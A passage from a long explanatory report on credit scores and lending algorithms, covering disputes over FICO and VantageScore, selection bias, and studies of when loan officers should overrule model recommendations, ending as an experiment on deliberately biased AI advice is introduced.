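| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Areas with a Black and Hispanic majority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

In the lowest income group, the standard score ranked more than a quarter of pairs wrongly. The new model cut the gap between that group and everyone else from 0.132 to 0.053, although 93% of the group had thin files by the paper's definition (less than ten years of history or fewer than three types of loan).

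The two papers disagree about how much a better model can improve predictions for people with thin files. Blattner and Nelson also tried machine learning, with hundreds of variables, and the gap between groups persisted. But they studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit report. In the smaller sample that Albanesi and Vamossy matched to mortgage records, minority borrowers dropped about one percentile in the ranking under the new model. The new model may help most with people who rarely apply for mortgages.

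### What "misclassified" means

Albanesi and Vamossy's best-known finding is that standard credit scores misclassify 41% of consumers. The industry sorts scores into five bands, from "deep subprime" (below 500) to "super prime" (above 780). The researchers used their own model to sort people into five bands of the same sizes, and counted anyone who landed in a different band as misclassified.

That figure is the rate at which two models disagree, and it would be above zero even if they were equally good. Someone at 659 needs only a small change to reach the 660 cutoff. Rona-Tas's three ordinary methods also disagreed about many of his British borrowers.

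The default rates are better evidence that the standard score was usually the wrong one. Among people with "near prime" scores of 601 to 660, about 22% defaulted. The new model reclassified 38% of this group as "subprime", and 35% of those people defaulted. It reclassified another 28% of the group as "prime", and only 7% of those people defaulted. A lender using only the standard score would have treated the two reclassified groups alike.

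The comparison favours the new model in some ways. The researchers retrained it every quarter, whereas mortgage lenders were still using a FICO formula from the 1990s. Developers of commercial scores must also follow rules that keep the scores explainable, such as never letting better behaviour lower a score. Albanesi and Vamossy don't name the score they tested.

The paper also misstates one of its own results. It says that low-income people who default drop 7 percentiles under the new model, but in its regression they drop less than one. The 7 is the difference between them and low-income people who repay. The new model would therefore help low-income people who repay, who gain 6 percentiles or about 33 points, without doing much to lower the rank of those who default.

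### The sellers' dispute

FICO and VantageScore now argue in public about whose score is better, because the mortgage market has opened to competition. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, had relied on the Classic FICO score since the late 1990s. According to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*, all their approved lenders have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 instead since 9 September 2026, but cannot yet use the newer FICO 10T. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* that VantageScore had more than 20% of the market for mortgages packaged into securities by late November.

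In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published FICO 10T scores for past loans, along with what happened to the loans. Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana (2026), in *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power*, tested both new scores on 46 million of these mortgages. FICO commissioned the work from Milliman, and FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* reports that 10T won on every measure and in every year. On one of them, the K-S statistic, its lead was about 5% outside the pandemic years and over 8% for the most recent loans. (The K-S statistic is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of payers who fall below it.)

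VantageScore has published several replies. Its *Five Fatal Flaws* objects that an earlier Milliman study, also commissioned by FICO, left out a period of economic stress in which VantageScore does best. The company's own assessment of August 2026 calls VantageScore 4.0 superior. VantageScore also distributes Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, which examined borrowers who had suspended their payments during the pandemic. Among Fannie Mae borrowers, 0.15% of the tenth ranked safest by VantageScore later defaulted, compared with 0.22% of the tenth ranked safest by Classic FICO. The report correctly calls this a 32% difference, but it amounts to 7 borrowers in 10,000, and the comparison is with FICO's old score.

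Anyone can download the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac data, so FICO's claim of a modest 5% to 8% lead is easier to check than most. A lead of that size matters to a company that buys millions of loans, but it matters less to an applicant than how much the two scores disagree about individual people. Milliman's *Cracking the tape* found a correlation of 0.85 between the scores. Using the score bands that set Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's risk fees, it found that only 52% of loans fell into the same band under both scores, and about 6% were three or more bands apart. VantageScore says that each score should have its own price grid. Separate grids could reduce the price differences that result, but the two scores would still rank people differently.

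Among borrowers with the same FICO 10T score, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less, and among borrowers with the same VantageScore, those with higher FICO 10T scores defaulted less. Each score therefore contains information that the other lacks. A lender that defers to "the credit score" defers to whichever product it bought, and a lender that bought a different one could make a different decision from the same credit reports.

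The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, will accept both new scores from January 2027. It will keep its minimum score of 500, or 580 for the smallest down payment, although Milliman warns that each score needs its own cut-offs. If a lender submits more than one score, the lowest will count. A borrower could then lose out because the lender submitted a second score that was too low for the borrower's actual risk.

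### The people whose loans nobody made

All these tests are subject to the selection bias described in the first section, because refused applicants have no repayments to count. A manager who judges a score by the default rate among approved borrowers will overrate it, because that rate leaves out the refused applicants who would have repaid.

The missing outcomes can also make a score look less predictive than it is. When lenders approve someone with a low score, they usually have a reason, such as a large deposit, so the low scorers in the records repay more reliably than low scorers in general would.

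The problem is severe in the mortgage data because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally required a Classic FICO score of at least 620. Almost all the borrowers in the 46 million loans had therefore already met that cutoff, and about 1% had a FICO 10T score below 620. A test on these loans can show which new score better ranks people who met the old cutoff, but it provides little evidence about those who were excluded.

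VantageScore's *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* makes this fair objection to Milliman's work, but the objection doesn't prove VantageScore's own case. The company says that it can score 33 million more adults than older models can, and that nearly 5 million of them are ready for a mortgage. FICO's *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal* replies that a score helps nobody unless it is predictive, but most of the loans needed to settle the dispute don't exist.

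Blattner and Nelson found two partial ways round the problem. One was to look at how people who were refused a mortgage handled their other debts, such as car loans. This is informative because, among people who had both, default on other debts closely tracked mortgage default. But someone without a mortgage has no mortgage payments to make, which may make their other debts easier to repay.

Their other method used the timing of bank inspections. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve the whole of their local community, and banks approve more loans just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly refused. If the bank's screening works, they should default much more often than its average borrower. If they default no more often, the bank had been turning away people just as safe as those it accepted, and its screening did almost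 nothing to identify risk.

### How a bad score can come true

A score can also help cause the default it predicts, because lenders charge people with low scores more. Imagine 200 borrowers who are alike in every way that matters and who each want $10,000 for three years. Their scores are assigned at random, half high and half low. The lender charges the high scorers 8% a year and the low scorers 24%, so their monthly payments are $313 and $392.

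Suppose that 5 people in each group of 100 will have a financial setback and be unable to pay even $313 a month. Another 7 could pay $313 but not $392. The other 88 could pay either amount.

| Group | Monthly payment | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a high score | $313 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 with a low score | $392 | 88 | 12 |

The low scorers default more than twice as often. A statistician who compared scores with outcomes would calculate an AUC of 0.61 and conclude that the score contained some useful information. But if everyone had paid 8%, each group would have had 5 defaults and the AUC would have been 0.5, so the price caused the seven extra defaults.

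Refusals can have a similar effect over a longer period. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so their credit file stays thin and their next score stays low. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the economists' term for unemployment that persists because it has already lasted a long time.

It is hard to establish how much of the measured accuracy of real scores comes from prices. Albanesi and Vamossy had no data on interest rates, and their own model has the same problem because it learned from borrowers whose old scores had affected what lenders charged them. A lender could find out by offering the same rate to a random sample of borrowers with different scores. Lenders can legitimately charge more for real risk, and equal rates would presumably not eliminate the difference in defaults. The difference that remained would be the part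 that the score had actually predicted.

### Following one's own score

People may also defer to their own scores by treating a higher number as proof that they manage money well. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested what happens when people see their score. They worked with the student lender Sallie Mae and followed more than 400,000 of its borrowers from June 2015 to June 2017. Sallie Mae randomly chose which borrowers would get quarterly emails saying their FICO score was available on its website.

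Delaware Business Now's *Study shows Sallie Mae customers who check credit score do a better* (2018) reports that borrowers who got the emails were 65% more likely to check their score. They also made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were less likely than other borrowers to overestimate their score, so the researchers suggested that the emails had corrected some people's excessive optimism.

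Because the emails went to borrowers chosen at random, the improvement can't be due to careful people being more likely to check their scores. But the emails themselves may have helped, since a message from a lender four times a year reminds borrowers that a payment is due, whatever score they see after logging in. The rise in scores adds little to the finding about late payments, because payment history is the largest component of the score.

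Paying on time is where the score and good money management agree most closely. They come apart in several other places:

- A borrower who owes $1,500 on a card with a $3,000 limit is using half of the available credit. A second card with the same limit cuts that to a quarter, which generally helps the score once the effect of the application has faded, although the borrower owes just as much as before.
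- A mix of loan types helps the score slightly. Someone who takes out a loan for that purpose pays interest to look more reliable.
- Someone who can't pay every bill may put the credit card ahead of the rent, since rent often never reaches a credit report. That protects the score and risks the home.
- Building up savings does nothing for the score directly, even though savings are what keep many people from missing a payment.

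One explanation that Sallie Mae has given borrowers for a low score is that they do not have enough revolving accounts, such as credit cards. This is a reasonable description of the formula, but it is poor advice for someone who finds it hard to stop spending. Albanesi and Vamossy's results also suggest that the formula gives too much weight to new credit and loan mix. Each accounted for 5% of the variation in their model's rankings, compared with the 10% that the industry states for its scores. The comparison is rough because the two sets of percentages come from different methods.

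Borrowers can reasonably watch their score for sudden drops, which may be signs of a forgotten bill or someone else's debt in their file. Beyond paying on time and keeping balances low, trying to raise the score makes most sense shortly before applying for a large loan, when a higher score might lower the loan's cost.

### From repayment to the rest of life

Albanesi and Vamossy note that employers and insurers use credit scores as well as lenders, and argue that the errors they found are a reason for caution. Another reason is that most events in a person's life are harder to predict than a missed payment.

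The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

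The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. Their measure gives 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the most complex machine learning models.

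Predicting whether a borrower will pay late is much easier than predicting whether a family will be evicted. The forecast covers two years instead of six, draws on millions of cases, and mostly assumes that people will go on doing what they have been doing. Last year's late payments correspond closely to next year's, while nothing in a family's file when a child is nine corresponds so closely to an eviction when the child is 15.

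Later work has made progress with richer data. Savcisens and colleagues, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), trained a model on detailed Danish registers of health, work and income. It was better than the other methods they tried at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues went back to the American families and interviewed 40 of them. Some outcomes had depended on events after the data ended, or on circumstances that no survey question covered, such as help from a particular relative or neighbour. A better algorithm could not have found these in the data, but a caseworker might have found them by talking to the family.

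## Loan officers who may overrule the machine

Many lenders let their loan officers overrule the credit model, partly because an officer can ask an applicant why past payments were late. Researchers have tested whether allowing this improves results, both at lenders and in an experiment with loan professionals.

### The case for following the statistics

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for statistics over expert judgement in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He looked at about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime after parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. The later review of 136 studies that Rona-Tas cites found more exceptions, but the formulas still did at least as well in most studies.

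Meehl also described when an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits. Someone who knows he broke his leg this morning has good reason to predict otherwise. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is decisive and easy to verify. Experts risk treating many ordinary facts as equally decisive.

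*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared car loans that a machine underwrote, deciding whether to lend and on what terms, with loans that people underwrote. The machine's loans carried higher interest rates, yet their default rate was 6.8% lower, or about 93 defaults for every 100 among the loans that people underwrote. Scienaptic, which sells lending software, describes the study as a randomised experiment covering 2 million applications and says the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit.

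Higher rates make loans harder to repay, so the machine's lower default rate despite charging more suggests that it judged risk better. But the gap came mainly from complex loans and from loans where the underwriters' interests differed most from the lender's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that underwriters had an incentive to offer low rates to win customers, a conflict between employee and employer that economists call an agency problem. Part of the machine's lead therefore reflects how the lender rewarded its staff, and a different pay scheme might have reduced it.

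In a 2022 paper, the accounting researcher Miao Liu compared the decisions of officers at a Chinese small-business lender, who mainly chose how much to lend, with those of a machine-learning model. The model did better. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu found that officers used fewer of the available facts and gave too much weight to the ones that stood out. They also tended to reason linearly, as if each additional 10,000 yuan of debt were equally worrying, when the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first.

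Comparisons like these can overstate how well the machine performs. James Wang, then an economics PhD student, points out in his opinion piece *Can loan officers outperform computers* that an algorithm built when the loans were made would probably have done worse than one built later. He argues that lenders earn most by using officers and models together. Liu's results fit that view if officers let the model assess the facts on file and spend their time finding out what the file omits.

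### A few well-aimed corrections

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications with the help of an algorithm's recommendations. The experiment varied how much the evaluators knew about each applicant and whether they could see the reasons behind the recommendation. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the gain differed across the four combinations of these conditions.

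Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gain came from evaluators correcting the small number of cases it got wrong, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

In a made-up example, an algorithm decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, and an evaluator reverses the most doubtful decisions first.

| Decisions reversed | Algorithm was wrong | Algorithm was right | Correct decisions overall |
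|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 912 |
| 50 | 34 | 16 | 918 |
| 100 | 54 | 46 | 908 |
| 200 | 74 | 126 | 848 |

After 200 reversals, the evaluator has caught nearly three-quarters of the algorithm's errors, but the lender would have done better without an evaluator. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, further reversals help only while more than half of them are right. When defaults are expensive, overturning a refusal requires a higher chance of repayment. For the imaginary lender in the first section, which loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, that chance must be at least five in six.

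Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators whose way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but this did not improve the joint decisions. Noticing contradictions in the algorithm's output did improve them. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a long record of repayment and a low level of debt as the most important factors. Such a conflict suggests that something is wrong with the model or its data, and an evaluator can spot it without knowing anything more about the applicant.

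Evaluators could find these contradictions more easily when they saw the algorithm's reasons. Lu says that showing the reasons made overrides more selective and more effective, but did not substantially increase their number. Together, evaluators and algorithm refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones.

Lu says the researchers gave some evaluators the model's reasons, and he attributes the gain to "sensitivity to inconsistency", explicitly not to scepticism about AI. ASU News instead introduces the study as evidence that officers do better when someone encourages them to evaluate AI advice critically. A bank that only told its officers to be more sceptical might get more overrides without getting better ones. Similarly, telling participants to verify advice did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

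The machine's explanations may be of little use to an evaluator who has little other information to compare them with. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led evaluators to rethink their first judgements, reduced gender bias and helped them find connections in the data that they had overlooked. The two papers share two authors and vary the same two factors, so they may draw on closely related data and are weaker as independent confirmation of each other.

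### A lender that brought its officers back

The lender that Chen and colleagues studied, a licensed company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small-business owners, has tried all three arrangements. Its officers made the decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model took over every decision from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final say over the model's recommendations.

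The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the company could no longer offset a high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing it towards a wider range of businesses, for which soft information was presumably more important.

The model analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who took the application. The loan officer decides and must write down the reasons.

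Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent more money, for longer and at a lower interest rate, than the model recommended.

| | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The model had recommended refusing 61% of these borrowers, so most of the loans in the study were overrides. The 61% is not the share of the model's refusals that officers overturned, because the data leave out applicants whom the officers also refused.

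### Estimating what the model would have earned

The company knows what it earned on these loans, but has to estimate what it would have earned by following the model. The researchers define an officer's contribution as

contribution (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the model's terms) / amount lent

Profit is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. In the paper's worked example, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took out 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan.

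The method assumes that someone offered half the limit would have borrowed half as much. It therefore halves the loan to 50,000 yuan, halves the repayments of principal, and recalculates the interest at the model's higher rate. The estimated profit is 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the 100,000 yuan actually lent.

This result depends heavily on how much the borrower is assumed to borrow on the model's terms. The borrower took out exactly 100,000 yuan, which the model's limit would also have allowed. If they had borrowed the same amount on the model's terms, the estimated profit would double to 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have cost the company 1,049 yuan.

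Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that people with larger limits borrow more, almost in proportion. But an officer may raise someone's limit because they learned in the meeting that the person needs more money, in which case the higher limit would not have caused the extra borrowing.

The researchers also assume that if the model had refused an applicant, the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. If the money had sat idle instead, the model's decisions would have earned nothing on it, and the officers' contribution would be larger.

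Under the researchers' main assumptions, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan under the officers and would have earned 12,109 yuan under the model, so the officers increased profit by about 9%. Their contribution per loan averaged 0.21% of the amount lent but varied widely, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

The officers made more profit than the model mostly because they made larger loans. The company rarely loses its principal. China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may put pressure on late payers through their relatives and business associates before the company goes to court. When nearly everyone eventually repays, a larger loan usually earns more interest. The officers' higher profit is therefore some evidence that the model was too cautious, but weaker evidence that the officers were good at telling one borrower from another. The officers set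 credit limits 27% higher than the model's and made 9% more profit, so a company with little money to lend might have preferred the model's terms.

### What helped the officers and what got in their way

The differences between loans reveal more about the officers' judgement than the average does. To find out what soft information the officers had used, Chen and colleagues asked research assistants to sort 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, then trained a language model to sort the rest. They compared the officers' contribution on loans with and without each kind of information, and with and without circumstances that might distort an officer's judgement.

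| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
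| Customer officer in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |

The useful facts are specific. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. Another wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. A model's data may include the rising debt but not the end of the renovation that caused it, and it has no record of the daughters' willingness to help. The officer still has to judge whether the daughters' offer is sincere.

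Loans involving personal ties did worse, even though an officer from the same province might know more about the borrower or get an honest answer more easily. This suggests that the officer's leniency outweighed any extra knowledge. Remote areas were a problem because loan officers are supposed to visit the customer officers who prepare applications, and they probably visit distant provinces less often. Customer officers there have more room to hide a borrower's bad record.

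Targets had a similar effect. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind on approvals contributed less. An officer might override the model to catch up with colleagues, regardless of the applicant.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. Chen and colleagues treat it as a likely problem when a borrower has loans elsewhere, because a model handles such complex cases better and officers should defer to it more. But a poor result on complex cases could simply mean that people find them hard. Requests for documents that the model has already processed are equally ambiguous. They might show distrust of the model or a careful check prompted by something in the meeting. The effect of these requests was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other circumstances.

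Until 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. From that date, it gave the default rate on recent loans the same weight as the number approved. After the change, information about family support and business prospects contributed more to profit, and the losses associated with shared origins and remote areas were no longer statistically significant.

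However, the losses associated with falling behind colleagues, with complex borrowers and with requests for documents grew, and signs of fatigue appeared for the first time. Officers who know they will answer for defaults may work harder on each case, and may also trust their own judgement too much. The company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes.

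### Defaults that the estimate can't separate

Miao Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would have been as likely to default on the model's terms as on the officer's. Suppose the model recommends lending 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 200,000 and the company loses 20,000 because the borrower cannot manage the repayments. The borrower could have managed the repayments on the smaller loan, so the model's loan would have made a profit, yet the method would assign it a loss of about 10,000 yuan. This makes the officer's mistake appear much smaller than it was.

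Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only loans that didn't default, and most of the results held, so defaults don't explain their findings about soft information and agency problems. But this test can't measure how much harm the officers did by lending too much, because it excludes the loans where that harm would appear.

A separate difficulty is that a Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because officers rarely refuse someone whom the model would approve, and when both refuse there is no disagreement to study. Liu accepts this for the average but not for individual circumstances. Officers may approve a doubtful applicant only when the soft information is especially good, so the approved loans would make soft information look more valuable than it is. He suggests the company report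 how many applicants the model approved and the officers refused. If the share is under 5%, there is little to worry about, but 20% to 30% would call for much stronger caveats.

The estimates are better evidence about which overrides should be reviewed than about whether this lender should have kept its officers, which remains unresolved. This is because errors in the model's estimated profit could explain the whole pattern only if they differed systematically between, say, hometown borrowers and others.

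### A slider for half the lenders

A randomised experiment avoids the need to estimate a hypothetical profit. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports one with 428 companies that give trade credit, letting customers pay for goods after delivery. The companies used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network scores their customers and recommends a credit line for each.

The researchers randomly chose half of the companies to receive a new slider that started at the recommended credit line. These companies could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half continued to see only the platform's scores and recommendations. Companies that received the slider increased their departures from the recommended lines by 18% more than the others did.

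These companies moved credit between customers without lending more overall. They made larger increases than cuts, which suggests they used the slider mainly to back customers the model had underrated. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores later improved more than the other group's did.

The improvement came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media. Researchers had traditionally treated all small private firms as hard to assess without a personal relationship. Costello and colleagues conclude that models now get useful information about many of these firms from other sources, so a lender's private knowledge adds less than it used to.

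Credit risk got worse among customers whom several suppliers were competing for. But the companies with the slider also gained more future orders, so they may have accepted some late payments to win business. The model predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, so an override that looks like a mistake by that measure can still serve the company's wider interests. The hometown ties in Zhejiang, by contrast, benefited the officer or the borrower and hurt the lender.

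Even the companies without the slider could depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It covered a fairly short period, and trade credit is simpler than a loan because it carries no explicit interest rate. One author sits on the platform's advisory board, and the finding that its model seldom needs correcting favors the company. Still, random assignment makes the experiment stronger evidence than the Zhejiang data that overrides can improve lending, but only for borrowers about whom the model has little information.

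### Why a vaguer score can help

All these lenders gave people a chance to learn something that was not in the model's data. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, removed that chance and tested how well professionals would use the score. They recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge real past applications. Each application showed the loan amount, income, age, time in the current job and a few other facts. The AI model had all this information and more, so the best strategy was to follow it.

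After some practice, each specialist judged 50 applications, ten in each of five conditions. In one condition, they had no help from the AI. In another, they saw its estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three, they learned only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
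|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact estimate | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The exact estimate produced no statistically significant improvement over no help. The yes-or-no message at 50 worked best, although it contained less information, and the specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact estimate.

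The explanation is that specialists count some facts twice when they add their own impression to the AI's estimate. The AI had already used the facts in the application, and the specialists form their impression from the same facts. This pulls their final judgement too far towards their own view.

Suppose that half of all applicants repay, and that an officer treats the two opinions as independent and multiplies their odds. The AI puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 55%, and the officer puts it at 40%:

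(55/45) × (40/60) = 0.81, a chance of 45%

The officer refuses, although the better-informed estimate favours approval. Now suppose that the officer learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%. If estimates above 50% average 75%, the message has odds of 3 to 1:

3 × (40/60) = 2, a chance of 67%

This time the officer approves. Grouping the narrow case with much stronger ones makes the message persuasive enough to outweigh the officer's doubts.

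The same grouping can also do harm. If the AI's estimate is 95% and the officer's is 20%, the exact figures combine to 83% and the officer approves the loan. With the simpler message, the combined estimate is only 43% and the officer wrongly refuses. The simpler message therefore helps only if it corrects more decisions in narrow cases than it spoils in strong ones. It did so in the experiment, but Dreyfuss and Hoong cite another study, of online workers checking facts, in which a less detailed signal was no better than the full one.

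The threshold has to be close to where the lender would switch from refusal to approval based on the AI's estimate alone. That was 50% here, because both kinds of mistake counted equally. "Below 70" includes many people whom the specialists should have approved, and "above 30" includes many whom they should have refused. The imaginary lender would need a threshold of about 83%.

American mortgage lenders already receive simplified advice of this kind. Fannie Mae's underwriting software sorts applications into a few categories, such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer", but the lender remains responsible for the decision. Gsenger and Strle's warning that a recommended action encourages automation bias applies to this design too. The simplified message worked by getting specialists to defer more, which helped only because the AI had all the information they had. Similar advice might lead a loan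 officer who has just heard a good explanation for a missed payment to give it too little weight.

The AI helped some specialists more than others, either because they needed the help more or because they were more willing to take it. Those with less experience did worse alone and improved more with the AI. Men improved nearly four times as much as women, although both did about equally well without it. When asked which kind of help they wanted, 69 specialists chose the exact estimate, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI. A lender that let its staff choose would therefore give many of them the format that had worked less well on average, although Dreyfuss and Hoong found some signs that people chose what suited them.

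### When to overrule the score

An officer who disagrees with a score can start by working out why. If the officer knows a fact that the model lacks, the override may well be right, provided that the fact is reliable and matters enough. For example, a relative's credible promise to help might raise an applicant's chance of repaying from 60% to 75%, but that would still not justify a loan at the imaginary lender, which needs 83%.

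If the officer disagrees with the model only because of a different reading of the same facts, Liu's 2022 paper and the experiment with loan specialists suggest following the model. *Second Opinions*, a study of the online lender LendingClub, provides some evidence against this. It used the company's random selection of some borrowers for human verification. Human review led to higher interest rates for these borrowers than for others with identical credit profiles, and the increases predicted defaults that the AI's estimates had missed. The study attributes this to reviewers interpreting the same information differently.

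A higher interest rate can itself cause a default, but the study concludes that the reviewers had mostly identified real risk. It also suggests that they may have raised some rates as a precaution, because they were unsure of the AI or worried about their own position. Their changes were therefore informative, even if not every one was justified.

Overrides that follow a pattern may not need an officer. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans whose scorecard ratings managers could change. Managers often changed the ratings substantially, but fairly simple algorithms could reproduce their choices with more than 95% accuracy. One reason for the changes was that the scorecard did not distinguish enough between loans in different industries. If managers keep making the same correction, a bank can check whether that correction predicts repayment and, if so, build it into the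 score. The managers could then concentrate on cases that no rule covers.

A lender can also identify many risky overrides in advance, because it knows whether an officer and an applicant come from the same place, whether the officer is behind on a target and how many files the officer has already handled that day. It could send risky cases to a different officer, or require a second opinion before the officer overrules the score. The Zhejiang figures suggest this would help most with hometown ties, where the loss per yuan lent was more than twice the gain from any one kind of soft information.

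To learn whether its officers' overrides work, a lender needs to record the model's recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for any difference. It can then follow the officer in a random half of the disagreements and the model in the other half. The loans it makes will show whether officers were right to approve applicants the model rejected, but to learn whether they were right to refuse applicants the model approved, the lender has to make some of those loans anyway.

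## Two experiments with deliberately biased recommendations

The lenders in these studies wanted their officers to notice when the model had misjudged an applicant. Employers, banks and European lawmakers also want human reviewers to notice when a machine favours one sex, nationality or race. Two large experiments gave people deliberately biased recommendations to test whether they would catch the bias. In the first, professionals chose the applicant whom the AI most strongly favoured only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the second, members of the public followed the most biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

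### Sums, loans and two kinds of AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and in a full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany and gave them five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. The average was 61. The same people played a trust game, in which a lender's 100 points grew to 300 and the borrower decided how many to give back. Borrowers could keep everything, but on average they returned 108.

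The researchers then trained models to pick out the top 30% of people on each task. A "generic" version used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. This is a narrow kind of fairness, because a model that doesn't use gender can still favour men if it rewards something more common among them, such as a high income.

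Finally, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. Before choosing, they all rated how much each characteristic mattered to them and said which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was.

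Professionals with an AI saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told those with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure that they did not discriminate. The professionals also had a small financial incentive to choose well, since the personnel staff earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and the bankers received whatever their borrower paid back.

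### How far the professionals followed the advice

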